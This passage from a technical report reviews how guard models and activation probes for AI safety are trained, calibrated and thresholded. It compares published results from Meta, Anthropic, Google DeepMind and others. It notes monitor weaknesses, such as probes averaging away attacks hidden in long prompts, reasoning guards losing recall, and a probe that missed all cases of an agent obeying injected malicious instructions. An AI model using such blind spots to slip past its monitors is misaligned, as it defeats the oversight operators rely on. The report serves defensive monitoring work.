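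To get a probability, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits of the two verdict tokens and ignore the rest of the vocabulary:

p = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_unsafe − z_safe)))

The difference between the two logits is therefore the guard's logit z, and the earlier results for two-class losses apply to it.

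*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses a slightly different rule. If the guard answers "safe", the score is 1 minus the probability of that token, so any probability on unrelated words counts as danger. Suppose a guard gives 0.998 to "safe", 0.0005 to "unsafe" and 0.0015 to everything else. The two-token rule gives a score of 0.0005 and the subtraction rule gives 0.002. At a threshold of 0.001, only the subtraction rule flags the request.

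The score also depends on the share of training examples that are unsafe. In *Safety Reconstructed*, for instance, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained a guard on 40,000 examples, half of them unsafe. Even a perfectly trained guard of this kind overstates the risk in ordinary traffic until the operator corrects for the lower base rate of unsafe inputs.

### Overconfidence in nine guards

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on twelve public datasets. Average ECE ranged from 14% to 29% across the six guards that classify requests, and from 11% to 28% across all nine on replies. On one set of requests, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. A guard could classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On a set of adversarial requests, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision,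 where precision is the share of flagged items that are dangerous.

They then tried to repair the scores without retraining. The table gives the average ECE in percent for four of the guards, before repair and after each of two methods. MD-Judge classifies only replies.

| Guard | Requests: none | Temperature | Contextual | Replies: none | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
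| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Temperature scaling improved the calibration of eight of the nine guard models when they classified replies, but usually by only a few points. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on one small dataset and applied it to all the others, because a deployer may have no labelled data from its own traffic.

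Contextual calibration needs no labels. The operator runs the guard on an input with no content, such as a single space, then divides the probability of each verdict on a real request by the probability of the same verdict on the empty input. WildGuard assigns a 99.5% probability of being safe to a blank request, so the correction multiplies the odds of danger by 199 for every request. A base-rate correction also multiplies all the odds by the same factor, but here the factor comes from a blank input and need not reflect how common danger is.

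The correction reduced the average ECE on requests for five of six guards but raised it on replies for seven of nine. These averages can mislead, because a guard that confidently flags everything has a perfect ECE on a test containing only harmful requests. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on two such tests but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

### Errors, calibration and ranking in 2026

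*Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) compared six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guards on the same items from seven benchmarks. Each benchmark contributed about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. The table shows the guards' results on six of the benchmarks and omits the seventh, on everyday morality, because it falls outside the guards' purpose. The ranking error is the error rate among the decisions an operator accepts, averaged over every possible confidence cutoff. The last column is a new calculation that applies each guard's error rates to 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, weighting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 999.

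| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | Ranking error | Penalty at the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 9.4% | 82,000 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% | 17.4% | 88,000 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% | 6.9% | 142,000 |
| Aegis, 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% | 8.3% | 204,000 |
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% | 14.0% | 347,000 |

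Flagging nothing would incur a penalty of 99,900, so only Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma would be worth switching on at their default thresholds, and only just. The two best-calibrated guards would do more harm than good. These penalties are probably too high for real traffic, since some of the harmless test items were written to look dangerous. (WildGuard and Aegis also had an advantage, because their training data overlap with the benchmarks of the same names.)

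A model with a low ECE can still miss most harmful items. Among the general-purpose models, OLMo 2 had almost the lowest ECE, 12.7%, yet missed 54% of harmful items. Its calibration error was 31% on harmful items and only 6% on benign ones. Llama 3.1 instead flagged 85% of benign items.

All six general-purpose models were overconfident. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and fitting one per model cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The benefit was much larger than in Liu and colleagues' tests, probably in part because Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, so the two sets were alike. But temperature scaling doesn't reduce OLMo 2's misses at a threshold of 0.5 or improve the choice of items for human review. If people check the least confident half of the decisions, the error rate among the rest falls from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma 2, but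 only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo 2.

Newer guards make better decisions than the four that Hu tested. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores on requests for the 8-billion-parameter versions of three guards: 73% for Llama Guard 3, 88% for Qwen3Guard and 91% for PolyGuard. But their probabilities are not as good as their decisions. In Lek and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard ranked harmful texts better than any other guard but had an average ECE of 13.8%.

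### Six ways to handle rare harm

Mishra and colleagues compared training strategies on data with few harmful examples. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models, and a language model labelled each reply by whether it complied with a malicious request. Only 1,535 of the 41,944 prompt–reply pairs, or 3.7%, were harmful. Two people also labelled 1,050 of the pairs, and all three sets of labels agreed on 90% of them.

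They fine-tuned five classifiers and tried six strategies for each: ordinary cross-entropy, a class-weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. Oversampling and undersampling raised the share of harmful pairs to 20%. For each classifier, they kept the strategy with the highest recall on validation data, using F1 to choose between strategies whose recall was within 0.02. The table shows the chosen strategies' results on test data. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) measures how well a classifier ranks harmful pairs above safe ones.

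| Classifier | Chosen strategy | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.683 | 0.644 | 0.755 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Oversampling | 0.646 | 0.613 | 0.751 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Class-weighted loss | 0.885 | 0.749 | 0.876 |
| WildGuard, 7B | Oversampling | 0.685 | 0.576 | 0.759 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.715 |

The best strategy varied across the five classifiers, with four different strategies represented. The results table shows only the best strategy for each classifier, so it doesn't rank the losses. Llama Guard's lead might come from the class weights or from the model itself. Mishra and colleagues write that plain fine-tuning does not work well with so few harmful examples, yet ordinary cross-entropy worked best for DeBERTa.

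Chance may also have decided some of the choices of strategy, because the validation set had about 190 harmful pairs. With that many pairs, a recall of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than the margin for a tie. Resampling to increase the harmful share from 3.7% to 20% also multiplies the reported odds by about 6.5, so a threshold of 0.5 then corresponds to a true risk of 0.13. If the selection rule used recall at a fixed threshold, resampling would look better even if it only raised the scores and left the ranking unchanged.

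The choice of labels mattered. Fine-tuning raised Llama Guard's AUPRC on these pairs from 0.252 to 0.885, partly because the new labels concern what a model wrote, whereas several of the classifiers were built to judge prompts. About half of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 8.5% led any of the seven models to produce a harmful reply.

Even the classifier with the best result would be hard to use when dangerous requests are much rarer. Llama Guard's precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 1.1%. If 100 in every million requests were dangerous, a classifier with the same error rates would flag about 88 of them and roughly 10,800 harmless requests, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged requests would be dangerous.

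### Training at the natural rate of harm

Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on prompts from Taiwan and compared two training mixes. One kept the full dataset's 7.2% unsafe rate, which is close to the rate in real chatbot conversations. (About half of the unsafe examples were variants generated by a language model.) The other had equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts.

| Training data | Examples | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | AUPRC |
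|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2% unsafe | 16,267 | 0.992 | 0.940 | 0.2% | 0.970 |
| 50% unsafe | 2,336 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.9% | 0.950 |

Under the odds rule for a changed base rate, balancing the classes multiplies the reported odds of danger by about 13, so the guard flags more prompts at a threshold of 0.5. The natural mix should therefore give higher precision and lower recall than the balanced one.

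AUPRC depends only on the ranking, so a shift in the odds can't explain why it differed. Both mixes contained about 1,170 unsafe prompts, but the balanced one left out more than 90% of the safe ones. Leaving out so many may have damaged the ranking, as undersampling did in some of the clinical simulations. The evidence is thin, however, because on a test set of 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts, the guard trained on balanced data caught only three more unsafe prompts and raised only four more false alarms.

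### An energy penalty on benign prompts

Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier that detects attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. According to Meta's model card for Llama Prompt Guard 2 (2025), its loss adds a penalty to cross-entropy for large negative energy on benign prompts. The card doesn't give a formula, but in the research on which Meta based the method, the energy of an input is

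E = −log(e^(z_benign) + e^(z_malicious)).

The energy is strongly negative when at least one logit is large, whereas cross-entropy depends only on the difference between the logits. A prompt with logits of 8 for benign and 0 for malicious gets the same probability of danger, about 0.0003, as one with logits of 4 and −4. But the energy is about −8 for the first pair and −4 for the second, so the penalty favours the smaller logits.

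Meta attributes false positives on unfamiliar text to overfitting on the benign training examples, and added the penalty to reduce them. Plausibly, a network trained with cross-entropy alone can learn to give familiar kinds of harmless prompt a large benign logit. A new kind of harmless prompt lacks the features of those prompts and may be misclassified as malicious. If the penalty keeps the benign logit small, the network has to rely more on signs of an attack.

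In theory, the energy penalty need not distort the probabilities, because a flexible model can subtract the same amount from both logits until the energy is acceptable. The reported probability then stays at the true risk. Focal loss and label smoothing do distort the probabilities, because they change the difference between the logits that minimises the loss.

On Meta's private benchmark of English prompts, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard to 97.5% for the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2, while AUC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998. AUC averages recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so it is barely affected by the range below 1%, which is the range that matters for a filter that may flag only a small share of harmless traffic.

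Meta credits the new loss for the higher recall, but the company also enlarged the training data, changed how the model splits text into tokens and dropped a category of label. The results show that a guard can improve greatly at low false positive rates. Because the card reports no test of the loss alone, they don't show how much of the improvement came from the loss.

### Training the confidence directly

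A more controlled test comes from Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*. They took 1,000 safety cases and presented each in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and a record of an AI agent's actions. They then fine-tuned a version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, using cross-entropy and two extra terms. One term makes the network represent different formats of the same case similarly. The other penalises confidence that is out of line with the model's performance on the same case in other formats:

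a × max(0, c − r − δ₁)² + b × max(0, r − c − δ₂)²

Here c is the confidence in the predicted verdict, r is the average probability the model gives the correct verdict in the other formats, and the two δ's are small tolerances. The weight a on overconfidence is larger than b. For example, if the guard calls a dangerous case safe with 0.95 confidence in one format but gives "unsafe" an average probability of only 0.3 in the others, the loss heavily penalises the gap of 0.65.

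The table gives the ECE in percent on three benchmarks whose formats or policies differed from those in training.

| Version | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard before fine-tuning | 49.2 | 41.4 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuned without the calibration term | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 |
| Temperature scaling instead of the term | 22.4 | 20.7 | 12.3 |
| Fine-tuned with the calibration term | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

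Removing the calibration term changed F1 by no more than about two points, so the term mainly affected the probabilities. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that a change to the loss can improve a guard's calibration on unfamiliar formats. But while the loss penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence differently, it penalizes a confidently missed danger and an equally confident false alarm equally, although their consequences can differ greatly. ECE also can't show whether a score of 0.001 is accurate.

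Lek and colleagues changed how the guard computes its logit. The guard estimates the text's log-probability under the labels "unsafe" and "safe", and the logit is the difference between the two. Training still uses cross-entropy on this logit, plus a term that rewards the model for reconstructing the text under its correct label. The aim is to stop the guard from relying on a few suspicious words.

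Liu and colleagues found some support for that concern when they replaced replies with a blank space. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank reply an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe request but only 16% after an unsafe one, so its score for the reply depended partly on the request.

Lek and colleagues' guard had an average ECE of 8.8% and made fewer wrong predictions with over 90% confidence than Qwen3Guard did. Its AUPRC was slightly lower, at 92.7% against 94.1%. The guards also differ in their underlying models and training data, so the new way of scoring may not explain the whole difference.

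### Thresholds set by the share of traffic flagged

An operator who sets a threshold of 0.001 by weighing misses against false positives needs accurate probabilities and an estimate of how harmful a miss would be. Deployers often start instead from how much ordinary traffic they can tolerate flagging. According to *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), deployment often requires false positive rates below 1%. Chu and colleagues report from their own deployments that false positives can substantially worsen the user's experience and raise maintenance costs.

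To flag 0.1% of traffic, an operator can score, for example, 100,000 recent requests and place the threshold just below the 100th highest score, without labelling any requests. With 100 requests above the threshold, the long-run share of flagged traffic is probably between 0.08% and 0.12%. If only one request in 10,000 is dangerous, this share is almost the same as the false positive rate.

This method uses only the order of the scores, so temperature scaling, base-rate corrections and the inflated scores of a perfectly minimised focal loss don't affect which requests the filter flags. The choice of loss can still help or harm the filter by changing that order, particularly among the highest-scoring safe requests.

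Scores also have to be distinct near the threshold, but guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict may not produce distinct scores there. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared such a guard with one trained to output only a label. The label-only guard had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. The reasoning guard gave 99.8% of inputs a score of practically 0 or 1, and at a 1% false positive rate it kept only about a tenth of its recall. *Reasoning's Razor* found that reasoning improved a safety classifier's overall accuracy but lowered its recall at the same false positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%.

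This is probably because the written reasoning usually states or implies the verdict, so the verdict token is almost certain by the time the guard predicts it. The score then reflects how well the verdict fits the reasoning and leaves out any doubt about whether the reasoning is right. *Reasoning's Razor* found that combining scores from the two modes recovered both high accuracy and useful recall at low false positive rates.

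Rounding can erase distinctions too. In an example from Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the greeting "Hello, world!" gets a score of 0.001, printed to three decimal places. At that precision, an operator couldn't tell a risk of 0.0006 from one of 0.0014. Storing the logits avoids this problem.

### When calibration matters again

An operator can't tell from the flag rate alone whether the flagged requests are worth stopping. Suppose missing a dangerous request is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If the service flags 1% of 1,000,000 requests, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, so the filter has to catch at least ten dangerous requests to be worthwhile. To choose the best flag rate, the operator needs to know the true risk of requests near the threshold, because flagging more is worthwhile as long as more than one in 1,000 of the requests just below it is dangerous.

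Calibration also matters when an operator combines guards. Suppose one guard minimises focal loss with γ = 2, another minimises cross-entropy, and the filter uses the higher of their scores. The focal guard assigns a score of 0.034 to a request with a true risk of 0.0001, while the cross-entropy guard assigns 0.01 to a request with a true risk of 0.01. The focal guard would therefore determine almost every low score. Replacing each score with its rank in ordinary traffic puts the guards on a common scale, but it gives the top 1% of a poor guard's scores the same weight as the top 1% of a good one's.

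Some services also use confidence to decide which cases to send to a person or a stronger model. Pham and colleagues found that their guard could handle 73% to 78% of cases automatically on the three unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 34% to 42% without the calibration term.

The share of dangerous requests can also change. If it rose from 100 to 20,000 in a million, a filter that always flagged the top 1% could catch at most half of them. A filter with a fixed score threshold could flag more requests as the danger rose, but it works only if the scores keep the same meaning, and small changes can alter that meaning. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in the instructions, Gemma 2's false alarms on the moral-judgement benchmark fell from 26% to 4%, while its misses rose from 6% to 46%. The small Qwen3Guard had an ECE between 2% and 9% on eight tests with ordinary prompts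 and replies, but between 40% and 49% on Pham and colleagues' unfamiliar formats. An operator who changes the instructions or applies a guard to a new kind of text therefore has to measure the flag rate again and label a fresh sample, including some requests that score below the threshold.

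## How should monitors that read a model's activations be trained?

Running a guard model means processing every conversation a second time. An activation probe avoids most of that cost by reusing numbers the guarded model has already computed. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results:

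z_t = w · h_t + b

Here h_t stands for the activations at token t, and z_t is the probe's logit. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which makes the probe a form of logistic regression.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that a probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter language model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

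### One label for a whole exchange

Training labels usually cover a whole exchange, meaning a request and its reply. But a probe that can stop a reply partway through must score every token, and the individual tokens have no labels.

Anthropic's earlier low-compute monitors avoided part of this problem by classifying only requests. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. They averaged the activations over all tokens and computed one cross-entropy loss per prompt.

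Averaging token logits works badly on long prompts. Suppose 20 tokens in a prompt of 1,000 are clearly dangerous, with logits of 8, and the rest have logits of −4. The average logit is −3.76, which gives the prompt a score of about 0.02. The remedy was to keep the trained weights but combine the token scores differently. The program converts each token's logit to a probability, keeps a moving average that gives the newest token half the weight, and uses the highest value of that average as the prompt's score. Five dangerous tokens in a row raise the average to about 0.97.

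Before this change, the probe performed worse than a dedicated classifier that used 0.6% as much compute as the guarded model. With this change alone, it performed better than a classifier that used 2% as much and worse than one that used 9%. The measure was log-space AUC, the area under the recall curve with false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% plotted on a logarithmic scale.

The same study retrained just the last layer of the language model as a classifier. This classifier's validation loss was much higher than that of fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test data, so a developer who chose classifiers by validation loss would have underrated it.

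### A loss that concentrates on suspicious tokens

*Constitutional Classifiers++* covers replies as well as requests and adapts the loss to token-by-token scoring. The calculation has three steps:

1. At each token, average the probe's logits over the latest 16 tokens. Call the result z̄_t.
2. Turn z̄_t into a probability and compute its cross-entropy, ℓ_t, against the label of the whole exchange.
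3. Add up these losses, giving each token the weight w_t = e^(z̄_t) / Σ e^(z̄_s), where the sum runs over all scored tokens s in the exchange.

The weights come from a softmax, so they are positive and sum to 1. Averaging in the first step limits the effect of a single odd token. If one token has a logit of 16 and the 15 before it each have −4, the average is only −2.75.

Suppose an exchange has four scored tokens, with averaged logits of −4, −4, −2 and 3. The weights depend only on the logits, so they are the same whether the label is "harmful" or "harmless".

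| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged logit | −4 | −4 | −2 | 3 | |
| Probability of harm | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.953 | |
| Weight | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0067 | 0.9915 | 1 |
| Weighted loss, harmful exchange | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.07 |
| Weighted loss, harmless exchange | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.0008 | 3.02 | 3.02 |

A harmful exchange may open with three innocent tokens. With equal weights, the loss would be 2.55, nearly all of it from those three tokens, and training would push their scores up. With softmax weights, the loss is only 0.07, because the probe detects the harm at token 4 and that token gets most of the weight.

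If the exchange is harmless, the probe's high score on token 4 is a false alarm. Weighting all tokens equally would give a loss of 0.80, but softmax weighting gives 3.02 because it puts more weight on token 4. This matches how the probe is used, since one alarm stops the reply regardless of the scores on the other tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues justify the weighting with an example of two exchanges that start with the same text, only one of which turns harmful. Ordinary cross-entropy would train the probe to output 0.5 throughout the shared opening. That accurately estimates the chance that the exchange will turn harmful, but a filter that acted on it would block harmless text. The weighted loss lets the score stay low until the harm appears.

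Because the weights always sum to 1, the opening of an exchange contributes little to the loss only if some later token scores much higher. Suppose the probe misses a harmful exchange, with logits of −6, −6, −6 and −4. The last token then has 71% of the weight, and the total loss is 4.6. The loss pushes the four logits up by a combined 0.99, about as strongly as ordinary cross-entropy pushes up the logit of one confident miss. Unlike the noise-robust losses, the weighting therefore doesn't weaken the correction when the probe misses a danger.

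This loss changes what the score means. When one token dominates, the loss is close to cross-entropy on the highest score in the exchange, so that score is the one to read as a probability of harm. It must first be corrected for the share of harmful exchanges in the training data.

### Results in testing and deployment

To test the loss, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic language model, and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured how many attempts still succeeded.

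Attempts succeeded most often against the probe trained without logit averaging or softmax weights. Adding either technique lowered the success rate, and using both lowered it the most, to about 1.4%. Using both also worked better than a loss based on the highest score so far, which gives a gradient to only one token at a time. Windows of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. All these versions used cross-entropy, so the experiment supports this way of weighting tokens but doesn't show whether focal or Brier loss would work better.

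At the same 0.1% refusal rate, the probe beat a small fine-tuned classifier and almost matched one about three times as large, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the logits of the probe and the larger classifier worked much better than either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes.

The production system uses both a probe and a fine-tuned classifier. The probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to the classifier, and the final logit is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, which ended on January 1, 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%. The probe can use a low threshold because a false alarm at that stage only adds some computation.

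### Does one technical term count for too much?

A weighting that favours the highest score may teach a probe to react to isolated technical words. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026), including Anthropic researchers, blame this for false alarms in legitimate scientific conversations. Their loss averages the logits of the eight highest-scoring windows and applies cross-entropy once, to that average. On harmless exchanges, it adds a small penalty when the logits of suspicious windows vary widely.

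The table gives log-space AUC, in percent, on tests about chemical weapons for probes on three language models.

| Training loss | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3, 8B | Gemma 2, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Eight highest windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Eight highest windows, with penalty | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

Most of the gain came from the eight-window average, although for Llama the gain was about as large as the variation between runs. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well removed its benefit, probably because real harm can appear in several separate places.

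On biological tests with Llama, the new loss raised AUC only from 0.974 to 0.982, but it raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by 36% in relative terms. On general high-stakes conversations, which were much shorter, it barely beat the softmax-weighted loss, and simpler probes often did better.

These gains are better established than the explanation for them. The 16-token windows start one token apart, so a single token appears in up to 16 of them, and one extreme token could produce all eight of the highest-scoring windows. He et al. also report that long, technical but harmless conversations still cause false alarms.

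### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Long inputs were a harder problem for Google's AI laboratory, because its Gemini models accept prompts of up to about a million tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used activations from one middle layer and ordinary cross-entropy with one score per prompt. They changed how the probe combines tokens into that score rather than reweighting the loss.

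An attention probe learns which tokens to emphasise and takes a weighted average. A MultiMax probe takes the highest value instead, so harmless text can't dilute a short attack. The selected design takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages. The table gives error rates in percent, and the overall error is a weighted average across nine test sets.

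| Monitor | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 13.7 | 6.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8 | 0.4 | 15.3 | 5.4 |
| Highest ten-token window | 1.2 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.2 | 1.3 | 9.4 | 2.4 |
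| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given instructions | 0.7 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 2.0 |

Monitors that averaged scores across tokens missed almost every attack hidden in a long prompt. Monitors that used the highest token score found these attacks but raised many false alarms, since among a million harmless tokens, at least one is likely to score high. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost. The monitor's design mattered far more than luck in training, as picking the best of 100 runs typically lowered the overall error by only 0.3 percentage points.

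Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's designs both rely on the highest score among short stretches of text, Anthropic's through the loss and Google DeepMind's through the probe's structure. He et al. compared versions of the two. On the chemical tests, Google DeepMind's design scored 4 to 9 points lower in log-space AUC than Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss. The exchanges in those tests averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the result may not hold for prompts hundreds of times longer.

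### Costs and false alarms at the threshold

The loss used to train the Gemini probes doesn't account for how bad each type of error is. Kramár and colleagues account for this after training, by choosing the threshold that minimises a weighted error on validation data. They give the false positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the share of attacks missed a weight of 5.

This seems to treat false alarms as ten times as bad as misses, but the weights apply to rates, and attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the weights would imply that a single miss is about

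0.9999 / (10 × 0.0001) ≈ 1,000

times as bad as a single false alarm, almost exactly the ratio assumed for the service in this report. If attacks were ten times as common, the same weights would imply a ratio of only about 100. An operator who uses such weights should therefore check them against an estimate of the base rate.

The threshold must also account for the monitor scoring each exchange more than once. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% chance of a false alarm on each score becomes about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent scores. The operator should therefore set the threshold using the highest score in each harmless exchange. The operator needs at least 59 independent harmless exchanges to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such exchanges will cause false alarms.

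In one of Gao's experiments, a probe predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it was processing. The probe's AUC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it missed all 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

### Labelling the token where the failure begins

Developers could also find where the failure starts in each training example and label the tokens directly. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) did this for replies that get stuck repeating themselves. It compared 26 ways of choosing and labelling tokens for probes trained with cross-entropy on Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter language model.

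The training strategies had almost the same AUC, but the share of tokens flagged just before a loop began varied several-fold. The selected strategy trained the probe on tokens around the start of the loop and labelled them positive from 256 tokens before it. Of the loops this probe detected, 66% triggered their first alarm before they began. The figure was 55% for a probe trained on all tokens, with positive labels only from the start of the loop. Each probe's threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of normal replies.

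Labelling tokens as positive before anything has gone wrong is the opposite of Anthropic's approach, which tries to keep scores low on harmless openings. Early labelling makes sense if stopping early is worth some extra false alarms. The result may not carry over to harmful requests, because these don't necessarily show the same advance signs as a loop.

### Training with a handful of dangerous examples

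For some dangers, such as a model deceiving its users, developers may have only a few confirmed cases and thousands of normal ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether the extra normal examples help. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers, using either equal numbers of positive and negative examples or all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

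The table shows the average change from using all the negatives, for the five probe types with the highest AUC. The text-message test used the probes trained on emails.

| Test | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall at 1% false positives, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall at 1% false positives, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
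| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest, plausibly because the probe can learn from them how much ordinary activations vary, which it can't learn from a few examples. The benefit mostly disappeared on text messages, where recall fell, so some of what the probes learned from the extra emails was evidently specific to emails.

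The linear probes used class weights. With one positive and 1,750 negatives, the positive counted 1,750 times as much as each negative. By the odds rule for class weights, this adds about 7.5 to every logit, and the operator has to subtract that amount before reading the scores as probabilities.

Doubling the number of positives by adding synthetic ones written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but increasing the number ten- or twentyfold made the results worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that success with spam, a simple concept for a language model, doesn't guarantee success with complex misbehaviour.

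### Do probes catch more than the model's own refusals?

A chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests is already a kind of detector, so a probe should add something to it. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (October 2026), using 15 open-weight models and 2,248 reworded prompts. Some prompts were harmful requests in innocent-sounding language, and others were harmless requests that sounded alarming. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold to flag the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%.

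| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 31% |
| Text classifier trained on the same examples | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard is a published monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. Neither it nor the linear probe identified harmful prompts better than the model's own refusals did when they read activations at the end of the request. Latent Guard caught more harmful prompts when it read activations just before the reply, but there it mostly detected the model's decision to refuse. When two models disagreed about a prompt, each monitor's output tended to match its own model's decision.

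The study counted refusals by searching replies for set phrases, which also explains part of the 44%. In a check of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

A linear probe reading activations just before the reply did worse when trained on more examples labelled for harm. With 100 examples per class, it caught 8 percentage points more harmful inputs than the model's refusals did, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer than the refusals. Mishra and colleagues interpret this as the probe moving away from the refusal signal that had made it effective.

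These results don't directly contradict Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's. The study tested only probes that read a single token position, not ones that combine scores across positions. It applied them only to requests, whereas Anthropic's probe reads the reply too, where the harmful content appears. A false positive rate of 4.5% is also 45 times the refusal rate in Anthropic's tests.

A monitor that works alongside refusals also doesn't have to catch more harmful requests overall than the model refuses, as long as it catches requests that the model would answer. When harmful requests were reworded to appear to serve a legitimate purpose, the models refused only 4.7% of them, while the best monitor reading activations at the end of the request caught 26%. Recall on the harmful requests that the model answers is therefore a more useful measure for choosing a training loss than recall on all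 harmful requests.

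## How does the loss shape a model's own refusals?

A chatbot has no separate danger score, so its refusals depend on how likely it is to begin a reply with words such as "I cannot". *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a 2026 paper on unnecessary refusals, therefore calculates a model's refusal probability by adding up the probabilities of common refusal openings from a list. The probability of each opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

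Supervised fine-tuning first shapes these probabilities, using cross-entropy on example requests and replies that include refusals. Preference training or reinforcement learning then adjusts them.

### What the last step of reliability is worth

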